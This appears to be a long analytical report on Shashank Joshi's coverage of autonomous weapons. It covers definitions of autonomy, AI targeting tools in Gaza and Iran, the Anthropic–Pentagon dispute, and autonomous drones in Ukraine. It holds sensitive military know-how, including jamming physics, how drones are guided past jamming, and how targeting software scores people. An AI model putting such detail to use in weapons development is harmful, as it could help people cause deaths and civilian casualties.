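# Shashank Joshi on autonomous weapons, human control and arms regulation

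## Joshi's work, the main terms and his 2019 briefing

Shashank Joshi is a British journalist and the Washington bureau chief of The Economist. Roush (2026), in *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*, reported the appointment in April 2026, after Joshi had spent nearly eight years as the paper's defence editor. He joined the paper in 2018 from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think-tank where he is still a distinguished fellow. His RUSI biography, *Shashank Joshi*, lists books on Iran's nuclear programme and India's armed forces, evidence to both Houses of Parliament, and a 2025 keynote speech in Paris on AI and war, given at the French defence ministry's invitation.

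Joshi has written repeatedly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Armed forces have long used simple versions, mostly fixed systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Better software has since extended this autonomy to cheap drones. Decision-support systems, a related kind of software, combine intelligence and propose targets or actions but leave the formal decision to a person. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus.

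### Whose view an Economist article gives

The Economist prints no bylines on its ordinary articles, so an article in it about killer robots is not necessarily by Joshi. The safest evidence of his opinions is what he has said in interviews and talks or written under his own name, as in the War Room, his weekly newsletter from 2023 to 2026. An unsigned article counts as his only if an outside record names him as its author. Leaders, the paper's editorials, give the collective view of The Economist. Joshi may well have helped to draft those on defence, but his job title alone does not prove it.

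Dates rule out some articles as Joshi's. The Economist's *Autonomous weapons are a game-changer* (2018), part of a special report on the future of war, appeared in January 2018, some months before he became defence editor. Roush (2026), in *The Economist hires Turner as defense editor*, reported that Alex Turner, a British Army officer, would take over the post in September 2026. An unsigned article on weapons from that autumn is no more likely to be Joshi's than Turner's.

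Even in an article that is certainly Joshi's, quoting an expert is only weak evidence that he agrees with them. "I see my job as not giving people the answers," he told the host of ChinaTalk, a podcast on technology and foreign policy, in a conversation dated 26 February 2025 (Schneider, 2025, *Trump's Pivot to Putin, AGI + The Future of Warfare*). He said he wanted to show readers what knowledgeable people were arguing about, with the case on each side, so an expert he quotes is someone he thought worth hearing. He acknowledged that his selection was not neutral, and described slipping an argument about military budgets into a piece on the future of drones so that readers would have to think about it. He also said the paper would never want to be an uncritical conduit for anyone.

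The other guest on that podcast was Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on new weapons at the Pentagon under President Biden. Horowitz praised an Economist article on defence innovation, which he credited to Joshi, but he did not give its title, so his remark cannot be matched to a specific article.

### Where a weapon becomes autonomous

Most writing on the subject starts from the human's place relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds a target, someone or something decides to attack it, and the weapon fires. The Economist's *How to tame autonomous weapons*, a leader of January 2019, used the standard terms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when a remote pilot pulls the trigger for a drone strike. With a human on the loop, the machine can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop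 it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the attack after launch.

These positions can change in use. A supervisor on the loop needs a working radio link and enough time to react. If jamming (radio interference) cuts the link, the weapon becomes unsupervised unless its makers have programmed it to hold fire. Being in the loop does not by itself guarantee much control either. Many governments and campaigners therefore speak of meaningful human control, which means control by a person who understands what the weapon or software is doing, rather than one who only presses a button.

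Suppose an officer launches a drone over a stretch of front to hit any tank it finds. Software on board checks the camera images for anything it has been trained to recognise as a tank, and the drone dives when there is a match, without anyone approving the attack. Is this an autonomous weapon?

For the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, it plainly is. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* applies the term to any weapon that, once a person has activated it, can "select and engage one or more targets" without further human intervention. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The officer has chosen only a category of object, and which tank is hit,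 and when, depends on what drives past. A weapon can meet this definition without being sophisticated, and even if a supervisor can stop it. The ICRC (2026) used the same definition when it renewed its call for binding rules in March 2026.

The Pentagon's wording is almost identical. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time. But the current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which includes "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Suppose the officer knows that five tanks are parked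 at a crossroads and sends the drone there. The Pentagon could class that drone as semi-autonomous, although software picks which of the five to hit. On the Red Cross's test it still looks autonomous, since nobody chose that particular tank. If the officer instead sends the drone to search for tanks that nobody has yet seen, it is autonomous under both definitions. Being classed as autonomous by the Pentagon can mean that senior officials have to review and approve a weapon, but it does not make the weapon illegal.

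Britain defined the term much more narrowly. In military doctrine published in 2017, the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for a system capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action from several alternatives. The tank-hunting drone matches pictures and doesn't understand intent, so under this doctrine it is only automated. A government that used this definition could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned or was likely to buy. In 2023, however, the ministry told a House of Lords committee that it had no operative definition of the term.

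So two governments can both promise never to build an autonomous weapon and mean different things. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says there is no agreed international definition, and the American one is under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole "kill chain", the linked software and sensors that lead from finding a target to striking it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published while the update was pending, argued more modestly for keeping the existing categories and tightening their wording, because people routinely use the categories interchangeably, which could at worst lead to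 dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy the weapons.

In 2025 Joshi told ChinaTalk that he sorts the uses of military AI into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight is intelligence work, such as searching satellite images for every Russian tank. Autonomy is a machine's ability to do something with little or no human supervision, such as moving from one place to another or finishing an attack. His main example was terminal guidance, software that steers a drone onto its target over the last stretch of flight even when jamming has cut the radio link. Decision support organises military operations by combining phone records, radio signals, radar images and other data into one picture, so that commanders can act faster than the enemy.

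"Autonomy" here is a broader term than "autonomous weapon". If a pilot picks out a tank on the screen and the drone then flies the last few hundred metres alone, Joshi would count that as autonomy. But because a person chose the target, the drone falls outside the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. The three uses share much of their technology but differ in how much has to happen between recognising a target and the explosion. Software that recognises a tank can mark it on an analyst's map, put it on a commander's list of proposed targets, or trigger a warhead.

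Joshi thought that anyone looking for transformative military uses of AI should look most closely at decision support, which he called difficult to define. The diplomatic debate, however, focuses on weapons that fire by themselves. The ICRC lists decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons among the military uses of AI that worry it most, and warns that they can be unreliable and unpredictable.

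### The briefing of January 2019

Joshi had explained the technology six years earlier in *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* (2019), a briefing, which is the paper's name for a long reported article. The attribution to Joshi comes from the research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, not from the paper. The portal lists the briefing among Maaike Verbruggen's media contributions and gives its title, date and author.

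Joshi began with the Harop, a drone with a warhead in its nose that Israel Aerospace Industries had been selling for more than a decade. It circles over a battlefield, too high to be heard from the ground. If an air-defence radar locks on to it, the drone follows the signal to its source and blows up the radar, itself and any operators nearby. Otherwise, it returns to base. Buyers, who include India and Germany, can instead have a pilot fly it remotely and pick targets through its cameras. The Economist reported that Azerbaijan had probably flown its Harops by remote control against Armenian forces in 2016, while those that Israel sent against air defences in Syria "may have been free to do their own thing".

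Joshi cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which in 2017 listed the Harop as one of 49 deployed systems that could detect possible targets and attack them without human intervention. By the Red Cross's definition, the autonomous weapons that campaigners wanted to prevent were already in several arsenals. Under the British doctrine of 2017, the Harop would hardly count as autonomous, because homing on a signal doesn't require understanding anyone's intent.

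It is also an easy case, because radars transmit and few civilian objects emit anything like an air-defence signal. A tank with its engine off emits no such signal, so a machine has to find it by sight. The briefing therefore emphasised progress in object recognition, the ability of software to identify what a picture shows. In the ImageNet contest, the standard test of the time, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The best entry failed on about 26% of pictures in 2011 and on under 4% in 2015. These were ordinary photographs, however, in which nobody had tried to camouflage the object.

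Joshi has drawn that limit himself. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that almost anything that moves on an emptied stretch of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, belongs to the Russian army, and that a drone there will not "accidentally hit a school bus full of children". He worried much more about how long it would take before autonomy was good enough for fighting in places like Tallinn, Taipei or Gaza. Horowitz agreed, and said cities were the last place one would expect to see autonomous weapons.

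Better recognition makes such weapons possible, but a pilot can look at the same picture. One reason the briefing gave for removing the pilot was the delay in controlling a drone by satellite. Communications satellites in geostationary orbit are about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. The picture has to reach the pilot and the command has to travel back, so the delay is about half a second, plus any lag from the equipment. That hardly matters when a drone is circling over a house, but it could be fatal in a dogfight or against an incoming missile.

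The other reason came from an interviewee, General Sir Richard Barrons, a former head of Britain's Joint Forces Command. He argued that states will give up human control to spare their own soldiers. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't fully support his prediction by itself. Unmanned machines can spare soldiers without giving up human control, since a pilot in a distant bunker is just as safe when every shot needs approval. Human control puts soldiers' lives at risk only when the link is too slow, when jamming cuts it, or when there are more machines than people to fly them. Barrons's prediction therefore depends on the technical problems that Joshi reported alongside it, and it is strongest for a war in which radio links keep failing.

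The briefing also included opposing views. Peter Roberts, then director of military sciences at RUSI, disputed the hope that machines would choose better than people. He told The Economist that anyone who accepts that humans make bad decisions should accept that "AI systems will make bad decisions—just faster". Horowitz, whom Joshi was already consulting in 2019, doubted that inspectors could verify a ban. These judgements cannot be attributed to Joshi. His own choices as the writer included opening with the Harop, hedging the account of its use in combat, and calling the name of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition for a ban, "an impressive bit of anti-branding".

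Almost eight years later, the United States is building a military command for unmanned weapons, for stated reasons that differ somewhat from General Barrons's. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the new headquarters, under a four-star officer, should reach initial operation by 1 October 2027. The officials in charge say its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones do. Their mission statement doesn't mention soldiers' lives or who approves an attack. A force of that size may still end up where Barrons expected, because there would be too few pilots to fly it.

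## Gaza and what human approval is worth, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli news outlet, published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of the software their army used to find targets in Gaza. The two main tools they described were Lavender, which marks people it rates as likely members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and The Gospel, which marks buildings. Both are decision-support systems that do not fire weapons. A person approved each strike, so formally there was a human in the loop.

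The controversy was over how little that approval involved. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and at one point as many as 37,000 people were on its list of potential targets, according to a summary in Fortune (2024). The officers said the army knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one source called the people involved a "rubber stamp" and said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Fortune could not verify any of this, because the sources were anonymous.

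At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals would take about 206 hours, so ten officers working eight hours a day would finish in three days. If each case took half an hour, the same officers would need about 230 working days. These figures only illustrate the size of the task, since the reports do not say that officers approved everyone on the list. If one in ten of the 37,000 people was marked by mistake, checking that each target was a man would rule out only the women among those 3,700.

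The army replied that Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, said that lawyers and more senior intelligence officers reviewed the software's suggestions afterwards. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 analysis, Christopher Elliott argued that the army's account and the officers' account could both be true, because the army was describing what the tools were designed for and the officers were describing how people used them in the first weeks of the war. That seems plausible, since a database that ranks people by suspicion becomes a target list once someone treats it as one. Elliott also noted that the army had not explicitly denied the 20 seconds.

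Elliott also used the air force's own announcements of 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, which would give each of them less than 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily. The first objection weakens Elliott's estimate of the time per target, while the second applies to the 20-second figure but not to the air force's figures.

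### Two articles in The Economist

The Economist's *Israel’s use of AI in Gaza is coming under closer scrutiny* (2024), printed that April under the headline "Who is in control?", opened with a warning that Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote in 2016 for the advocacy group Article 36. They said that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not really exercising human control. The article said that this seemed to have happened in Gaza, according to +972's account.

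In June The Economist's long briefing *Model major-general* (2024) developed the warning into a broader argument. No known outside record lists Joshi as the author of either article, so this report attributes their arguments to The Economist. There is some circumstantial evidence that he wrote the briefing. According to a University of Oxford profile, his recent briefings covered modern warfare and defence technology. The briefing's main claim, that AI-assisted command may matter more than killer robots, is also close to what he told ChinaTalk eight months later. But a colleague could easily have held the same view.

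In June The Economist argued that control depends on what people know and decide before an attack, as well as on who triggers it. It thought a drone that finds and hits its own targets might pose few problems if its users understand how it behaves and send it somewhere with known military targets and no civilians. But commanders who approve software's target suggestions without understanding them have "abdicated moral responsibility to a machine", even though a person makes the final decision. A drone that attacks without human approval can therefore be under better control than a bombing campaign in which a person approves every target.

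This is a good argument against treating human approval as sufficient. It is weaker as a defence of autonomous weapons, because the drone's users not only understand it better but also use it where there are no civilians. If they sent it into Gaza City instead, the main thing they would understand about it is that it could not reliably distinguish fighters from everyone else.

According to the briefing, decision-support systems would become harder to understand. Arthur Holland Michel, who had written on the subject for the Red Cross, said that critical systems of this kind did not yet make wide use of modern machine learning. He expected them to do so, and for vaguer tasks, such as predicting an enemy's intentions. If software identifies a tank in a picture, an officer can look at the picture. It is much harder to check a prediction about someone's intentions, or Lavender's prediction that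 someone belongs to Hamas.

Brianna Rosen, a former official at America's National Security Council, went further, telling Responsible Statecraft that "the doomsday scenario of killer algorithms" was already unfolding in Gaza. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, said in a September 2024 analysis that the Israeli tools were not autonomous weapons but raised similar problems. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would therefore not prohibit Lavender.

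### Loose rules or bad software

The Economist concluded in June that if the Israeli army had used Lavender as reported, the fault lay with "over-expansive rules of engagement and lax operators", not the software. Some of the reported facts fit this conclusion. Commanders allegedly accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and more than 100 for a senior one, so strikes could kill large numbers of civilians even if the software worked as intended. Experts quoted in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, +972 Magazine's follow-up to the original investigation, made a similar argument. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that the technology was problematic, but that how the army used it depended on "human decisions".

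His organisation's analysis is more critical of the software. It relies partly on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, about a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was Lavender or a closely related tool. The tool uses positive unlabelled learning. Developers give a program data on people the army already suspects, along with unlabelled data on the wider population. The program identifies the characteristics the suspects share, then scores everyone else by how closely they match.

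A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the unit's commander, suggests that those characteristics might include belonging to a chat group with a suspect and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. People displaced by war also change phones and addresses, so a displaced family could start to resemble a militant cell. The laws of war presume that a person is a civilian, and Human Rights Watch argued that such scores in effect reverse that presumption. But it had no access to Lavender, so its account of the tool is partly inference.

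It also said that users could not see how the algorithm reached a score. This is a problem for The Economist's judgement, because even a conscientious officer with an hour to spare could not have found out from Lavender why it had marked someone. But the officer could have gone back to the raw intelligence, and +972's sources said nobody required this, so The Economist was right to blame the procedure on that point.

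Other faults are harder to attribute to either people or software alone. Officers set the score above which a person becomes a target. If they lower it, the list includes more people who only weakly resemble militants. That is a human decision, but the score is also a software setting, and an officer who sees only the finished list may not know that anyone has changed it.

Noah Sylvia, a researcher at RUSI, judged in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that the army had used AI to find more targets faster, not to choose them more carefully. He also saw no sign that it was feeding the results of mistaken strikes back into its models, which would leave them repeating the same errors. Yet he concluded that any failures of accuracy must be "blamed solely on human choices". The Economist also blamed people, but only for how the models were used. Sylvia included the people who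 build and test them, writing the next year in a yearbook article for IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean policy institute, that the risks depend on how models are "trained, tested and employed". If developers train a model badly and the army issues it anyway, people are certainly to blame, but the software is also faulty.

Speed matters too, because loose rules do far more damage when they are applied to more targets. The Gospel could produce up to 100 targets a day, whereas human analysts had found about 50 a year, according to GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute. Over a full year, that rate would produce 730 times as many. Some people familiar with the army's practices told reporters, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that automation had helped to make the army more tolerant of civilian deaths. If they are right, the software was part of the reason the rules became so loose.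 GRIP was more cautious, saying that the destruction might have been the same without AI, given the scale of Israel's retaliation, and that there is no way to know. The Economist's judgement is therefore sounder on who was to blame than on what caused the deaths.

### Whether machines choose better

The June briefing also quoted people who disagreed about how good such software could be. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, said that existing systems could not recognise hostile intent, or tell a child with a toy gun from a short soldier with a real one. He concluded that they "cannot be used lawfully". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said that an enemy could print patterns on lampposts so that a weapon would identify the lampposts as tanks. Both objections apply most directly to weapons that identify targets through a camera. Lavender identifies suspected members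 of a group without visual evidence of weapons, so its typical mistake is to flag people who know a militant but are not militants themselves.

Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer who now works for Fujitsu, argued that if machines produce fewer false positives (civilians marked as targets) and fewer false negatives (fighters the system misses) than people do, especially under pressure, it would be unethical not to let them decide. Tamir Hayman, a general who led Israeli military intelligence until 2021, said that in most of the army's tests the machine had been "far, far, far more accurate" than the human. He gave no figures and did not say what the tests had measured.

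Even if he is right, a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Suppose analysts who found 50 targets a year were wrong about ten of them, and software producing 100 a day was wrong about one in ten. The software would have half the analysts' error rate, but it would make as many mistakes every day as they made in a year. Dear's condition compares machines and people on the same set of decisions, but in Gaza the software also multiplied the number of decisions.

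Hayman opposed automating strikes. He admitted that it was tempting because it would speed up the process enormously, but said that when the machine did make mistakes they were "horrible mistakes", and that an army could end up breaking international law. Sariel's book, by contrast, described people as a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Keeping people in that role is only worthwhile if they have time to say no.

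### Iran and the Anthropic dispute

Few of Joshi's recorded remarks address these issues. The doubts he expressed to ChinaTalk in 2025 about autonomy in Gaza concerned weapons, not Lavender. In Schneider, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he explained decision support using the example of the system American headquarters had used to help Ukraine for three years. In March 2026 he was a guest on *How AI is really being used in war*, an Economist podcast episode about Iran and Ukraine, but the published notes do not quote him. He has no known remarks on Lavender or on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

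The Economist returned to the subject that March, after America and Israel had attacked Iran, in an unsigned article, *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. It described Maven, the American decision-support system built largely by the software company Palantir. If an Iranian posts on Telegram that a missile-launcher has just driven past, Maven can match the post with satellite data on military radio signals, propose a target and identify a suitable weapon. A European general told the paper that such software was taking armed forces from ten targets a day to 300, and that they hoped for 3,000.

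Checking 3,000 targets a day for ten minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of more than 60 officers on eight-hour shifts. Yet one of Maven's attractions is that it needs fewer people. A retired colonel who had led its development in one army corps said a classified study had found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Unless commanders assign some of the people they save to checking, each target will get less attention. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Sylvia said commanders were already under greater pressure to create targets quickly.

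On 28 February, the first day of the strikes, what was probably an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 175 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon attributed the strike to a targeting mistake during an attack on a nearby naval base. An official told the Times that the school's site had once been part of the base. The Economist suggested that nobody had rechecked an old entry in the target list, and did not say that AI had picked the school. An analyst told the paper that strikes in Gaza had often killed families who had moved into buildings that Hamas had left.

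An officer could understand the software perfectly and still approve a target like that, because the mistake is in the record and somebody has to notice that the building has changed. Another official said that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Pentagon staff who work on protecting civilians by 90%. As in 2024, the paper thought the trouble often lay more with the people than with the computers, but this time it had stronger evidence, since it could point to specific cuts in the staff who might have caught such errors.

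Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about a different danger. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted to use AI companies' models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said it would challenge the penalties in court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

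The Economist called the worry about autonomous strikes hypothetical for now. It said Claude did some work inside Maven but did not identify objects in images. If the paper's June 2024 argument is right, Anthropic's limit also misses a more immediate risk. An officer who glances at a target Claude helped produce and then approves it is not using a fully autonomous weapon, so the limit would not obviously apply. The Pentagon has since recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can review strike damage and produce a new target list within minutes.

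## Ukraine and the military case for autonomy, 2024 to 2026

Ukraine's drone units first wanted software to steer a drone onto its target after the pilot had lost contact. This was a narrower job than in Gaza and Iran, where armies valued software chiefly because it found targets faster.

Many of their drones are FPV drones, small, cheap attack drones that a pilot flies using goggles that show the view from the camera. The pictures and the pilot's commands both travel by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and once the noise is much stronger than the pilot's signal, the drone can no longer pick up the commands. Troops put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the interference is worst at the end of the flight. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is five kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer sits on the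 target, the jammer's signal at the drone is about six times as strong as the pilot's with two kilometres to go, and 2,500 times as strong at 100 metres.

Terminal guidance avoids this problem by letting the drone fly the last stretch without a radio link. While the picture is still good, the pilot marks an object on the screen. A small computer on the drone then finds that object in each new image and steers to keep it in view. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) described a demonstration outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot picked out a moving car, a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, and he let go of the control stick. The company's software can fly the drone for the last 500 metres without the pilot, but a person still chooses the target.

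Controlling drones through fibre-optic cable defeats jamming without autonomy. In his farewell essay as defence editor, The Economist's *Wars* (2026), Joshi wrote that Russia had pioneered this method during the battle over Kursk and that both sides now use it. (The essay is unsigned, but an Economist newsletter and Small Wars Journal's *The Dangerous Delusion of the Knock-Out Blow* (2026) credit him with it.) A cable gives a jammer no radio signal to drown out, and the pilot keeps control until impact. But every drone still needs a good pilot, and good pilots are scarce.

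### What a hit costs

Joshi told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that highly trained drone pilots in elite units hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time, and average pilots perhaps 15–20%. With software flying the last few hundred metres, or in some cases the last two kilometres, the rate rose above 80% after about 30 minutes' training, which he called "phenomenal". His figures came from conversations with Ukrainian operators and from what he was seeing at companies that build the guidance systems. He thought the improvement mattered especially in Europe, where shrunken armies without reserves would struggle to train replacements for those lost in the first round of a war.

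He gave no prices. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds a $100 chip, about the lowest price The Economist gave for such chips in June 2024.

| | Hit rate | Cost of each drone | Cost per hit | Drones needed for 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, unaided | 15% | $500 | about $3,300 | 667 |
| Elite pilot, unaided | 75% | $500 | about $670 | 133 |
| Any pilot with guidance | 80% | $600 | $750 | 125 |

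The chip cuts the cost per hit by more than three-quarters for an average pilot but raises it slightly for an elite one. At these prices, any pilot who already hits with more than two drones in three would save money by leaving it out. William Owen, a military editor whom Joshi quotes in his essay, gives a higher price of $3,000 for an FPV drone, at which the chip would pay for itself even with an elite pilot.

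The saving in manpower may matter more than the saving in money. Rob Lee, a former American marine who studies the Russian armed forces, told ChinaTalk in October 2025, in a discussion that included Joshi, that an FPV team normally has four soldiers. They often walk the last two or three kilometres to their position carrying everything. Cutting the number of launches from 667 to 125 spares such teams a lot of time near the front.

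The 80% hit rate is the least certain of Joshi's figures, since it seems to rest on what the makers told him. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports a similar figure from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law. He said that preliminary results from one brigade showed the hit rate rising from 20% to 80%. That is also a maker's figure, so it doesn't independently confirm Joshi's. It is also unclear whether either man was counting every drone launched or only those that got close enough to lock on. If they counted only the latter, and a third of the drones failed before that point, the overall rate would be 53% and each hit would cost $1,125. That would still be far cheaper than an average pilot's hits, but much more expensive than an elite pilot's.

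A drone that hits its target may also fail to destroy it. Lee described how a Ukrainian brigade used more than 60 FPV drones in May 2025 to stop two "turtle tanks", which carry heavy improvised protection. A video showed many drones stuck in the first tank's external wiring, and better steering would only have put more there. The tank stopped because its gearbox exploded.

Hit rates also don't last. Joshi recalled in his essay that jamming cut the hit rate of Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, from 70% to 6% in a few months. A drone that steers by camera is immune to that kind of jamming, but smoke and decoys can defeat it. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, who leads Britain's Integrated Warfare Centre, told Joshi that drones need new code every few days and often new hardware within six months. An 80% rate from early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what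 the same chip would achieve now.

With this sort of guidance, Lee said, the operator can click a button once the camera is on something, and the drone will more or less follow it. He added: "I wouldn't call it AI, but some people do." The Kyiv Independent compared it to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. That comparison is fair to the simplest versions, which follow a patch of pixels and can lose it when a vehicle drives into shadow. The Fourth Law's neural network recognises the vehicle itself, so it can keep tracking it through shadows and tree cover. The difference matters less for beating a jammer than for later uses, because software that can recognise a vehicle can also search for one. Azhnyuk told NPR that his kind of image recognition could let a drone choose its own target.

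### The pressure to let drones choose

The Economist's unsigned June 2024 briefing gave a general reason to expect armies to take that step: "AI begets AI." If one side uses software to find and hit targets faster, the other may have to do the same to keep up. Its example was air defence, where armed forces have relied on advanced software to track incoming threats since the first computers.

But an officer deciding whether to attack a parked tank usually has more time than one defending against an incoming missile. A British officer told The Economist that in the conventional wars of the day, a person could nearly always approve or reject a strike in time. The paper was less sure this would hold in an intense war with Russia or China. On this evidence, the need for speed is a much better reason for automating air defence than for letting drones pick out soldiers.

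Jamming creates a more direct need for autonomy. Terminal guidance works only if the pilot can see the target before the link fails. If the defender's jamming range exceeds the distance at which the drone's camera can make out a vehicle, the pilot has nothing to lock on to. The attacker then has to use a cable, find a stronger radio, or let the drone search for the target itself. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that the case for using autonomy to overcome electronic warfare had been obvious for decades, and that Ukraine had shown it working at scale. He expected it to spread, and asked listeners to imagine the Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine with the same guidance.

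Ukraine's disadvantage in manpower also strengthens the case for autonomy. The Kyiv Independent put Russia's advantage in numbers at about three to one, and Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy will multiply Ukraine's FPV force "by a factor of 100". Barrons's 2019 prediction depended on this condition, that there would be more machines than people to fly them. This argument for autonomy doesn't depend on software having better judgment than a pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

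According to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine has no intention of letting its long-range drones choose their own targets any time soon, because they spend too much of their flight over Russian cities. These drones have the strongest technical reason for autonomy, since they fly far beyond radio contact.

### Open ground, cities and swarms

Joshi made much the same distinction in 2025, when he contrasted the emptied battlefields of the Donbas with Tallinn, Taipei and Gaza. Some sellers of the technology accept it too. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, told The Economist in 2024 that a missile launcher's appearance, heat and electronic emissions together are so distinctive that "you just can't be wrong". He was thinking of a fleet of landing craft in the Taiwan Strait, and conceded that AI would be least relevant to urban warfare like that in Gaza.

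Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a person but could not reliably distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. One reason was that developers had trained it mostly on footage from cheap analogue cameras. A drone in the Donbas may therefore attack the right person only because nobody else is there.

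Lee's description of the front makes even that less certain. Russian soldiers now slip through in ones and twos and may walk ten kilometres past the front line, which has made public maps of it less and less accurate. Ukrainian infantry are in the same area, sometimes under orders not to shoot and give themselves away. Joshi's point about school buses still stands, since few civilians remain. But his assumption that almost anything moving belongs to the Russian army is much weaker where the two armies overlap, and a drone that can't tell them apart might kill Ukrainian soldiers.

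Readers often asked Joshi where the drone swarms were. In October 2025 he explained that a swarm, in the technical sense, is a group of drones that communicate and coordinate, not just a large number of drones. Britain's Brimstone missile, designed about two decades ago, already does a little of this. If one missile in a salvo picks a tank, another can pick a different one. A true swarm would let one pilot choose a target and launch hundreds of drones at it.

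His doubt was about physics, because the drones have to exchange radio signals, which interfere with each other more as the number of drones grows. If every drone communicates directly with every other, three drones need three links, 25 need 300, and 100 need 4,950. Engineers can reduce the number of links by having drones relay messages, but the drones still share the same limited set of frequencies. Horowitz had pointed out in February that the enemy can also jam the signals. He thought armies might prefer to have one person oversee perhaps 50 weapons, each finding its own way over the last two kilometres without communicating with the others.

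Small swarms do seem to work. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, citing The Wall Street Journal, described three Ukrainian drones that flew towards a Russian position at night and decided together when to strike. Joshi's objection starts to matter only with much larger swarms. He also thought that drones would stop being cheap if each of their weaknesses were fixed in turn. If you give a drone long range, resistance to weather and jamming, contact with its swarm and a heavy warhead, he said, "congratulations, you've invented a cruise missile", though perhaps a cheaper one.

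### The killings reported in 2026

In the same conversation, Lee said he did not know how soon a drone would be able to fly to a given map square and find targets there by itself. Ukraine had already tried this, if a report published eight months later is right.

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, described a trial two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area. The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry who heads the drone-maker Aero Center. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. At the front line the drones switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode, and from then on nobody approved their attacks. Because they were searching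 for targets that no operator had yet seen, they would count as autonomous weapons under both the Pentagon's and the Red Cross's definitions.

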